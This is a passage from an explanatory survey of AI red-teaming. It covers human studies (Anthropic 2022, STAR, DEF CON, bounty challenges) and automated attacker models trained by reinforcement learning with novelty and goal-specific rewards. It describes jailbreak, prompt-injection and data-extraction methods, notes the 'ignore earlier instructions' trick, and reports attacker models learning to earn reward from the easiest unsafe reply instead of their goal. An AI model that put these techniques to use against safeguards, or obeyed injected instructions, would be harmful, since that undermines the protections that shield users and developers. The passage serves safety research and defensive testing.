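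CSET's main concern is that the narrow meaning of "red-teaming" tends to direct attention to safety, meaning harm from misuse or malfunction, and away from security against malicious actors, who might, for instance, use a chatbot's plugin to extract data that the model can reach. Some companies already use the term more broadly. Google's published account of its red team includes backdoor attacks, in which someone manipulates a model so that a particular word or input triggers a hidden behaviour. Nvidia's includes tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through how they would handle a failure. CSET also warns regulators against using "red-teaming" for all AI testing, because red-teaming is only one phase of a wider search for failures.

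Sinha, Grimes and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, but they propose bringing AI red-teaming back into cybersecurity instead of renaming it. Their central argument is that attackers will take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of them does not imitate a real attacker. They add that security red teams have absorbed new technologies before, including the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

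They support this with a comparison of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages of a security exercise, such as agreeing terms with the host organisation or scanning for weak points. The comparison gives good reason to think each group could learn from the other. It also shows that the two practices had little in common in 2025, largely as the sceptics had said.

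*From Firewalls to Frontiers* also describes the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own institutions, such as separate bug bounties and centres for reporting flaws. On this view, forcing AI red-teaming into the structures of cybersecurity would hold it back while the technology is changing fast. This argument has some merit. Programmers can often fix a software bug with a small code change, whereas researchers have studied adversarial examples in image recognition for over a decade and made little progress in preventing them. A jailbreak may be similarly hard to remove permanently.

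The paper answers that security teams also work with flaws they cannot fully fix, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. They patch known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out, and add layers of defence. With the right controls, engineers can build a secure system out of insecure parts. The electricity supplier's best fix worked this way, by keeping full account numbers away from the bot.

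The two sides are partly talking about different things. The sceptics describe what most people do when they red-team a chatbot, and "stress testing" is a fair description of what someone can do with an hour and a chat window. Sinha and colleagues describe what a company ought to do before it connects a model to customer records or a bank account. Their argument seems stronger in that case, because an attacker who wants the records can reach them in several ways, only some of which involve the model. Their approach would also improve tests that consist only of prompts. They relay the complaint that jailbreak researchers often don't ask whether an attacker could find the same material with a web search, but a security team that had first defined its adversary would have asked.

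### Penetration tests and benchmarks

People also confuse red-teaming with two other kinds of test. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. The testers usually work through an agreed set of machines and look for as many weaknesses as they can find in the time available. A security red team instead picks one goal and takes whichever route leads there. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Everyone who uses it gives each model the same questions, so the scores are comparable. The electricity supplier could use all of these on its bot:

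| Kind of test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Asks the bot the same 500 billing questions that other bots have answered | A wrong answer |
| Adversarial testing that seeks no harm | Searches for the misspelling of a tariff's name that most confuses the bot | A wrong answer |
| Red-teaming by prompt | Tries to talk the bot into revealing an account number | A real account number in a reply |
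| Penetration test | Looks for weaknesses in the web server and the staff login page | Any weakness that would let an intruder in |
| Security red team | Tricks an employee into giving up a password and heads for the customer records | Access to the records, especially if nobody notices |

One test can belong in two rows. For example, a penetration tester who types a message that makes the bot run a forbidden command on the records database is also red-teaming by prompt.

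Benchmarks are easier to separate from red-teaming, because a red-teamer can change the next question after seeing the last reply. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), in which Microsoft's red team describes its work, describes red-teaming as an attempt to go beyond model safety benchmarks by imitating real attacks on whole systems. *Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for new ways to evaluate AI, contrasts static benchmarks with red-teaming, which can simulate how people use a product. Because red-teamers adapt their questions, two red teams never ask quite the same ones, which makes it harder to tell which of two models did better.

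Red-teaming also overlaps with capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do. CSET considers the boundary between them particularly unclear. Testers can measure a model's knowledge by asking a version without safeguards how to grow a dangerous virus. They can use the same prompt on the finished product to test whether its safeguards keep that knowledge from users. Companies often report both tests as red-teaming.

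The distinction between red-teaming and benchmarks also becomes less clear over time, because researchers often save successful attacks and reuse them. The conversations that Xu and colleagues collected became a standard test for later chatbots. Reusing old attacks takes little effort and is a good way to check whether an update has reopened an old weakness. *Reality Check* recommends repeated rounds of red-teaming partly for this purpose. But attacks that people wrote to break one model may be poorly suited to the next, and developers may have trained the new model on them. A good score then shows only that the old attacks no longer work, which is weaker evidence than withstanding new ones.

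Jia and Liang retrained a reading program on paragraphs to which they had added misleading sentences, and it learned to ignore the misleading sentences. When they moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different false answers, the program did almost as badly as before the retraining.

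## How do people red-team a model by hand?

Attacks that broke one model may not work on the next, so many developers still pay people to write new ones. The organisers recruit testers and give them instructions. The testers talk to the model and rate how badly it behaved, reviewers check some of the conversations, and the developer uses the failures to fix the model. Ganguli and colleagues described each of these steps in 2022. They collected almost eight times as many attacks as an earlier chatbot study by Xu and colleagues.

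### The 2022 Anthropic study, step by step

All 324 workers lived in the United States. The researchers recruited 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about their background, about two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks.

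Workers had instructions to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say offensive or harmful things. The instructions included a few optional example topics. Workers had to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation. Before starting, they wrote a short description of the attack they planned.

The software then connected each worker to one of twelve models, chosen at random, without revealing which. Each time the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, the choice also became training data for a preference model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would find less harmful. It gives each reply a harmlessness score, which is lower for more harmful replies.

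At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. The researchers also recorded the lowest harmlessness score of any model reply in each conversation. The two measures tended to agree, but conversations with the same self-rating often had very different harmlessness scores.

To find out whether other people would see the same successes, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

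κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. For the original worker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted a 3 or 4 as success and anything lower as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the worker's own rating. Even on this yes-or-no question, agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The raters probably disagreed partly about what counts as harm, since nobody had defined it for them.

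The last step was simple because the researchers worked for the developer. They trained the preference model on attacks against one of the twelve models, then used it to make other models safer, so nearly half of the attacks (17,739 of 38,961) targeted that model.

### Which models were hardest to break

The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (another name for weights), and there were four types of each size:

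- The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt, so that it would reply like an assistant.
- The prompted model had 14 sample conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model generated 16 replies at each turn, and the worker saw only the two with the best harmlessness scores.
- The fourth type went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained it to produce replies with high harmlessness scores.

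Only the RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, as measured by the harmlessness score. The other types showed no clear trend with size. Rejection sampling gave the strongest protection overall, although the largest RLHF model matched it on the harmlessness score. The researchers suspected that rejection sampling did well partly by favouring evasive replies. Prompting a model with the 14 sample conversations made little difference, which surprised the researchers because the same prompt had reduced toxic replies in an earlier test with a fixed set of inputs. They suggested that the fixed inputs were less adversarial than people in conversation.

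The finding about size is weaker than it first appears. Workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The trend appears only in the harmlessness score, which RLHF had trained those models to increase. A larger model may have become safer, or it may only have become better at producing replies that the preference model scored highly. The researchers checked that differences in the workers' skill and in the harmfulness of their plans did not explain the result, but this doesn't rule out the second possibility.

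### How STAR assigned the attacks

When workers could choose their own attacks, some reused one sentence many times and changed only the group they wanted the model to insult and the first letter of the insult. This made sense for people paid by the conversation, but the researchers learned little from it. STAR, a method Weidinger and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives testers much more specific instructions.

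In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. These averaged about 16 turns, while most of those in the Anthropic study had four or fewer. Software wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with random values for up to five parameters. The instructions specified which rule the model should break, how adversarial to be, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. Testers also had to choose a topic before starting. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions named a demographic group to target, such as women or Black men.

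STAR also changed who judged the replies. Two annotators rated each conversation, and if the attack targeted a demographic group, they normally belonged to that group. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged conversations in their own fields. To measure the effect of matching, STAR also had people outside the targeted group rate some conversations. Members of the group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) The gap was clear for hate speech, at 50% against 41%, but for stereotypes it was small enough to be chance. Attackers were not significantly better at getting the model to attack their own group than at getting it to attack others.

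STAR's annotators used a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings in writing. If two annotators' ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. Many disagreements were about principle, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it, or whether the attacker is to blame when a trick makes a model break a rule. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, which can be read much like kappa. The studies differ too much in task and scale to show whether STAR's raters agreed more than Anthropic's. A clearer benefit of STAR's method is that developers can read why people disagreed and rewrite ambiguous rules.

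STAR's attacks covered the topics the researchers were targeting, mostly gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics, but were no more widely spread than those from the Anthropic study or DEF CON. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, the Anthropic study, DEF CON, and a set that real users had flagged as bad, then grouped them by similarity into 20 clusters. The three largest clusters held 56% of STAR's conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The abstract's claim that STAR has better coverage, meaning that its attacks reach more of the possible failures, is therefore broader than this evidence supports.

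Random assignment also allowed an analysis of race and gender together. It showed that the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women, a pattern that separate analyses would have missed.

The same data suggest that all three exercises missed much of what bothers ordinary users. About 30% of the conversations that users flagged fell into a cluster on advice and recommendations. That cluster contained only about 1% of STAR's conversations and an even smaller share of those from the other two exercises. Some of this gap may come from differences in writing style, which can affect the clustering.

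### Experts, open events and bounties

Other exercises use different testers and rewards. Three well-documented ones are the biology work in Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the DEF CON event whose figures appear in the organisers' slide deck, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, and the bounty in HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

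| Exercise | Testers | Effort | What counted as success | Published yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 2023 | Biosecurity experts | Over 150 hours in six months | Accurate information that could help someone cause harm | General findings, without counts |
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 conference participants | 50 minutes per session | Completing any of 21 set tasks | 2,702 accepted submissions |
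| Claude challenge, February 2025 | 339 volunteers | Over 300,000 chats in eight days | Getting answers to forbidden questions at eight levels | Four winning teams |

Anthropic's crowdworkers sometimes asked the model for bomb or drug recipes, but the researchers could not be sure they knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. The biology project avoided this problem by working with specialists from the start. The specialists and Anthropic's staff first worked out which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would need to be. By this standard, one alarming reply is weak evidence of danger, because causing harm often takes many correct pieces of information. The specialists then learned to jailbreak the model, which they used through a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public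 products.

The red-teamers found that the model sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level answers, though rarely in most areas they studied. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic considered the added danger small in July 2023 but expected it to become serious within two or three years. It also reported that changes to training and filters on the model's output reduced the risk. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive.

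The DEF CON organisers wanted a broad range of participants, including people whom technology companies seldom consult. They brought people to Las Vegas for the event, including 220 community college students, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants sat at 156 laptops and chose from 21 tasks, which ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to making a model invent a mountain range. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. Graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%, though the slides give the rate as 45%.

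People could choose their tasks, so attention was uneven. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, while a task about models overcorrecting for bias drew 191. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* reports that 76% of submissions on faulty maths succeeded, compared with 20% of those that tried to get a model to excuse human rights abuses. These rates cover only conversations that participants thought worth submitting, so they overstate how often attempts worked. The article gives 2,702 as the total for submissions, which conflicts with the organisers' slides.

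The most useful finding from DEF CON was that asking a question with a false assumption in it was a dependable way to get false information. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's largest iron producer, which it is not, and the chatbot accepted the premise. The organisers' later report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warns that ordinary users may mislead a model in the same way by accident. By contrast, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts.

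DEF CON was much less useful for comparing models. The conversations were not labeled with the developers' names, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with several layers of protection.

The February 2025 challenge was narrower and tested whether anyone could get past the classifiers Anthropic had built to block questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers guarded a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the challenge had eight levels, each with a forbidden question. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do it with a single universal jailbreak, which would be far more useful to someone who wanted to misuse the model. It paid four teams a total of $55,000. According to HackerOne, which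 ran the challenge with Anthropic, one team had a universal jailbreak, another had one that was nearly universal, and two used several different jailbreaks.

This shows that skilled people could defeat the safeguard and that few of those who tried succeeded within the week. The 300,000 chats don't provide a meaningful attack success rate, because they include attempts by people who were learning how the system worked and trying variations on the same idea. The prizes also gave participants little reason to report a weakness that affected only one level.

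Larger contests soon followed. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan hosted one run with the UK AI Security Institute. It reported that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to do specific harmful things, and that about 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The 22 models were anonymous during the contest, and the prizes totaled $171,800. Some of the bounties held in 2026 allow a comparison with an automated system.

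### From findings to repairs

Finding a failure helps only if someone who can fix it receives a usable report. The DEF CON organisers focused their 2024 event on this kind of reporting. Participants wrote reports about flaws in one model, OLMo, instead of looking for single prompts that would cause failures in several models, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). A flaw meant any unexpected behaviour outside the model's documented purpose and limits, so participants had to show how a reply conflicted with the documentation. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a possible $10,000. For the third event in the series, the organisers offered bounties for finding errors and gaps in the tests that developers use to measure models, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*.

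Government institutes can work more closely with a developer than contest participants can. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Both received prototypes of safeguards before launch, along with versions of the model that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of protection. Anthropic also showed them how its classifiers scored each attempt, so they could tell when they were getting closer to evading them. At critical times, the teams were in touch every day.

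With this access, the institutes found several universal jailbreaks. One of them led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because blocking that attack alone would have left similar attacks possible. Anthropic concluded that bounties produce many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses. This seems plausible, but the two groups had very different access, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference came from expertise.

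Microsoft is also seeking help from outside the company. In May 2026, its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced partnerships with the US and UK governments that include work on more systematic and reproducible adversarial tests. In July, Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise that testing now requires.

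Through the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its own red-teaming exercises. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* that the University of Washington received $25,000. The gifts come without conditions, which protects the labs' independence but also means they have no obligation to test anything for Microsoft. The network of specialists is therefore more likely to affect Microsoft's products directly.

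### What people notice

One reason to use people is that they know things the developer doesn't. The clearest recent evidence comes from Singapore, where more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in a 2024 government exercise (Singapore AISI, *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2025). A second exercise in January 2026 involved more than 80 testers from 14 countries, including linguists, sociologists and security specialists. IMDA (2026), the Singapore agency responsible, reports that the testers trained on a practice application and then had three hours to extract secrets from seven simulated applications, which were built in English and then localised into each team's regional language.

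Attacks that exploited how a model breaks text into tokens succeeded in 22% of attempts in English and 53% in regional languages. Attacks that exploited the model's uneven ability across languages succeeded in 48% and 59%. Attacks that relied on politeness, authority or local custom succeeded more often in English (38%) than in regional languages (26%), and a fourth kind worked about equally well in both. The comparison is imperfect because the same people attacked the same seven applications in both languages, and could have used what they learned in one half of the test in the other. But the results support testing in the languages that customers use. Knowledge of which attacks worked was also quite specific to the language. Vietnamese testers solved their easy tasks within half an hour, but didn't get comparable results when they tried the same approach on applications in other languages,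 including Malay.

People can also recognise harms that nobody thought to list. Reviewers in the 2022 Anthropic study sorted attacks into 20 categories and put many under "Other". The researchers also found a group of attacks about animal abuse and another that sought misinformation in subtle ways. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* is that the human element of red-teaming is crucial.

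But people also miss some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues observed no attacks that asked for malicious code, even though Anthropic's models had been trained partly on computer code. Staff who tested the models informally found that asking one to play a malevolent character could produce harmful replies, but the workers' published data contained no attacks of this kind. Recruiting more workers similar to these might not have filled the gaps.

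### Money, time and distress

Anthropic paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold. In STAR, judging the results took about as much labour as attacking the model (1,622 and 1,614 hours), for a total of about 23 minutes per conversation. A bounty shifts much of the labour cost to participants, since those who don't win a prize aren't paid.

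The work can also be unpleasant. Ganguli and colleagues drew on research about content moderators, who face a similar risk when they review disturbing posts for social media companies, and interviewed professionals who had managed such work. The advice included giving specific warnings, letting people avoid subjects that upset them, and paying for time, because quotas add to the stress of seeing harmful material. The researchers considered reviewing riskier than attacking because reviewers read conversations they had not chosen to start. They limited reviewing to Upwork workers, who shared a chat channel with the research team and could preview and skip conversations.

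The Mechanical Turk workers who wrote most of the attacks had fewer of these protections. They could choose their topics and received advice about taking breaks, but their pay depended on how many sets they finished. This arrangement, which the advice warned against, also encouraged the repetitive attacks.

In a survey, reviewers rated how strongly they felt ten emotions after a batch of work, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", against 1.73 for "attentive", and some reviewers wrote that the tasks were fun. This is reassuring but thin evidence, because it comes from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, all from the group with the most support. The averages could also be low even if one person was distressed, and the responses came in too irregularly to show whether the effects built up over time.

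STAR paid participants by the hour, at or above a living wage, and gave them rest breaks and ways to opt out. But testers who are assigned a rule and a target group have less freedom to avoid what upsets them, and they have to write some of the abuse themselves. STAR's instructions acknowledged that this might feel uncomfortable and promised that nobody would attribute the messages to them. STAR also assigned hateful conversations to annotators from the group under attack. Those annotators were more likely to recognise hate speech, but it may also have hurt them most, and the study did not measure how reading it affected them.

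## How is a language model made to write attacks on another model?

A language model can write attacks much faster than people can, and using one spares people from writing abuse. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used an attacker model to write questions for a target model and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. They tested four ways of generating the questions. The strongest was reinforcement learning, which scores each attack and trains the attacker to make high-scoring attacks more likely. Its main weakness is that the attacker tends to repeat a few attacks that work, and much of the later research tries to correct this.

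### From questions to failures

In 2022, researchers used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. They gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote the next item. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions, then sent them to the chatbot. A smaller version of Gopher estimated how likely each reply was to be offensive and flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%.

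Most of the questions were small talk about work, family or hobbies. Only about 2% were offensive themselves, compared with 36% of the questions that paid workers had written to provoke earlier chatbots. The automated questions therefore exposed failures that a polite user might meet. They also exposed some that were missing from the workers' data. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in that data. One joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text, so a developer would know what to remove.

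Researchers can use the same method to test for other harms by changing the opening of the list. When they changed it to produce questions asking for phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 replies contained one. Some were real people's mobile numbers, and in one reply the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own. The researchers also had the attacker hold whole conversations with the chatbot. Offensive replies became more common as these conversations went on, which single questions could not have revealed.

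### Four generators

The method described so far is zero-shot generation, in which the attacker's prompt contains no examples of successful attacks. In few-shot generation, the researchers added five earlier questions to the list for the attacker to imitate. They chose these at random but strongly favoured questions that had drawn offensive replies. A question's chance of selection was proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 1 was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.

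For supervised learning, the researchers retrained the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had worked. They went through the data only once so that the attacker would not memorise it. Starting from this retrained model, they used reinforcement learning to train three versions of the attacker, with different penalties for drifting from the starting point.

They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which compares the short word sequences in each question with those in 1,000 others and records the closest match. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more variety. The table also gives the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

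| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
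| Paid workers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the heaviest penalty, reinforcement learning did about as well as the paid workers on both success and variety. This comparison is a little unfair to the workers, who had been attacking other chatbots and could normally follow up on a reply. With the lightest penalty, the success rate tripled, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

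A smaller attacker, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, also worked. Using few-shot generation with an even stronger preference for successful examples, it drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, with a Self-BLEU of only 33.7. However, 36% of its questions were offensive, so it lost the advantage of finding failures through polite conversation.

### The reinforcement-learning objective

An attacker that cares only about its score can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Researchers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the objective in roughly this form:

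maximise E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π₀), where x ~ π(x) and y ~ p(y|x).

Here π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, and π₀(x) is the probability that the original model would have written it. E[r(x, y)] is the judge's average score over many attacks. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)), summed over all x.

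D is zero if the attacker has not changed, and large if the attacker often writes things that the original model almost never would. The weight β sets how much the score must improve to justify a given increase in D.

Perez and colleagues used a variant of this. They penalised drift from the supervised attacker and scored each reply as −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. A reply rated 50% likely to be offensive scored about 0.7, and one rated 99% likely scored 4.6. Text from the attacker without a question mark scored −3, which kept it writing questions.

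### Why the attacker repeats itself

The objective has an exact solution, which explains part of the repetition. Let q(x) again be the probability that x draws a harmful reply. The best possible attacker then writes x with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × e^(q(x)/β).

Suppose the original model writes two questions equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%. If β is 0.05, the best attacker writes the more successful question e^(0.4/0.05), or about 3,000, times as often as the other. The attacker almost never writes the second question, even though a question that succeeds half the time is still a serious problem for the developer.

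A larger β would keep it. At β = 0.5, the ratio between the two questions is only about 2. But if the original model was equally likely to write the 90% question and a question that never works, the attacker then writes the 90% question only about 6 times as often as the other, so it wastes many more attempts. Hong and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. Raising β made the attacks more varied but less successful, and no value they tried gave both variety and success.

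Real training can produce more repetition than the formula implies. Under the formula, two questions that succeed equally often keep their original relative odds. In training, though, only questions that the attacker writes are scored, and the objective does not reward the attacker for finding new ones. A question that succeeds early becomes more common, so it is rewarded more often and becomes more common still, while equally good questions may never come up.

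A success rate doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose the electricity supplier runs two automated attackers against its bot, and each extracts a real account number with 50 of its 1,000 messages, a success rate of 5%. All of attacker A's successes are rewordings of a single pretext, in which the sender claims to be the new tenant at an address. Attacker B succeeded twice with that pretext and twice with each of 24 others.

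The supplier then changes the bot so that the new-tenant pretext no longer works. Attacker A's success rate falls to zero, while attacker B's falls only to 4.8%. If the supplier had run only attacker A, it would probably have concluded that the bot was safe, even though 24 known pretexts still worked.

### Rewards for novelty

The simplest way to get more varied text from a language model is to raise its temperature. Hong and colleagues tried this, but even an attacker trained at a temperature of 2.0 fell well short of the variety they wanted. They had more success by adding three terms to the objective:

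− λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

The first term is an entropy bonus, which keeps the output random by being large when x is something the attacker rarely writes. B₁ and B₂ are novelty rewards, which compare x with the attacker's earlier attacks in training. B₁ is higher when the wording overlaps less with those attacks, and B₂ is higher when the meaning differs more. The difference in meaning is measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The weights λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ control how much each term counts.

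The entropy bonus did little by itself. An attacker can choose randomly among a few known attacks without ever finding a new one. The novelty rewards made a larger difference because an attack earns less reward each time the attacker repeats it.

The attacker in these experiments was GPT-2, a small model with 137 million parameters. When the target was another copy of GPT-2 continuing film reviews, the new terms made the attacks more varied at about the same success rate. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the terms also increased the success rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful attacks were harder to find in that setting, so better exploration helped more.

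They then attacked Llama 2, a Meta chat model that had given no toxic replies to an existing set of test prompts. Their attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labeled toxic. But the replies in the four examples in the paper's main text are odd rather than abusive. One wrongly says that the user is a language model and cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gave it a 94% chance of being toxic. At least some of the 196 prompts therefore seem to have exposed a weakness in the classifier rather than in the target.

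According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), another paper on varied attacks, existing novelty rewards for attacks that differ in meaning from past ones can help at first but become less effective as training continues.

### Choosing goals before writing attacks

An attacker trained with novelty rewards still has to work out which harms to pursue. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI instead had a language model write a long list of goals in a separate step, each with its own test of success. For example, if the goal was to make the target tell users that they had won a car, the test was whether the reply mentioned winning a car. Another language model applied the test, and the probability it gave to "yes" became part of the attacker's score.

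Separate tests make it possible to search for failures that no general classifier could detect. One example is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or other material that a model reads for a user. Answering like a pirate is a failure if the instruction to do so came from a web page rather than from the user.

The attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, since a model with safety training might refuse to write attacks. The target was GPT-4 Turbo. The attacker's score was a product of several factors:

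- whether the attack succeeded
- whether it stayed close to a sample attack for the same goal
- whether it differed from the attacker's earlier attempts
- whether it was short enough to resemble something a real person might write

The score multiplies these factors, so an attacker can't easily make up for a low value on one with a high value on another, as it could if the score added them.

In the multi-step version, the attacker made five attempts at each goal during training and was given its earlier attempts as input. From the second attempt on, its reward was higher if the new attack differed from the most similar earlier one. One variant compared only the style of the attacks, by removing from each embedding the directions that reflected the goals. This discouraged the attacker from using one trick for every goal.

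For prompt injection, the multi-step attacker succeeded in 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for a model given only a prompt and one example. Its attacks were almost as varied as the other model's. The researchers trained the attacker on injections in web pages, then tested it against the same target with new goals and with injections in the output of software tools. It could therefore handle some change in both the goal and the setting.

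They also tried to get unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo, and used OpenAI's moderation classifier to decide which attacks had worked. In these results, a higher diversity score means more variety.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without diversity rewards | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
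| Novelty rewards from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, multi-step | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, multi-step, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The multi-step attacker's success rate was about 10 points lower, but its attacks were much more varied. Results differed considerably between training runs, especially for the novelty rewards, where the margin of error on the success rate was 42 points.

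The attackers also mostly failed to pursue their assigned goals. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that met the assigned goal, the success rate was 3% for the multi-step attackers and 15% for the single-attempt version. Half of the success score came from the moderation classifier, and the attackers had learned to earn that half by eliciting whatever unsafe reply was easiest to get. This did not happen with prompt injection, where only the goal's own test measured success. Separating goals from attacks therefore works best when attackers have no easier way to score well than meeting the goal.

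### When no classifier exists

Even when a goal comes with its own test, someone has to know what a failure looks like. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) consider the case where the testers have only a rough idea. They argue that red-teaming is most useful in this case, because a developer who already has a good classifier can use it to filter the training data or the replies. They used a three-step method to make a version of GPT-3 produce false statements.

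The researchers first explored what the model tends to say. They collected statements it offered as facts, grouped them by similarity, and sampled evenly from the groups to get 20,000 varied statements.

In the second step, they established what would count as a failure. Two people labelled each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The labellers earned at least $20 an hour and first had to pass a six-question test. The researchers added the "neither" option after seeing how many statements were opinions, vague or too obscure to judge. The labels record what people commonly believe, so a statement that camels store water in their humps counted as true.

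The two labellers agreed on 60.5% of the statements. On another 27.7%, one of them chose "neither", and on 11.7%, one chose "true" and the other "false". Of all the statements, 60% counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither. The researchers trained five classifiers on these labels.

The third step used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to exploit GPT-3's weaknesses. The attacker earned a reward when the classifiers classified GPT-3's completion of its prompt as false with high confidence, and another for writing varied prompts. The classifiers marked 74% of GPT-3's completions of these prompts as false, compared with 30% of its original statements.

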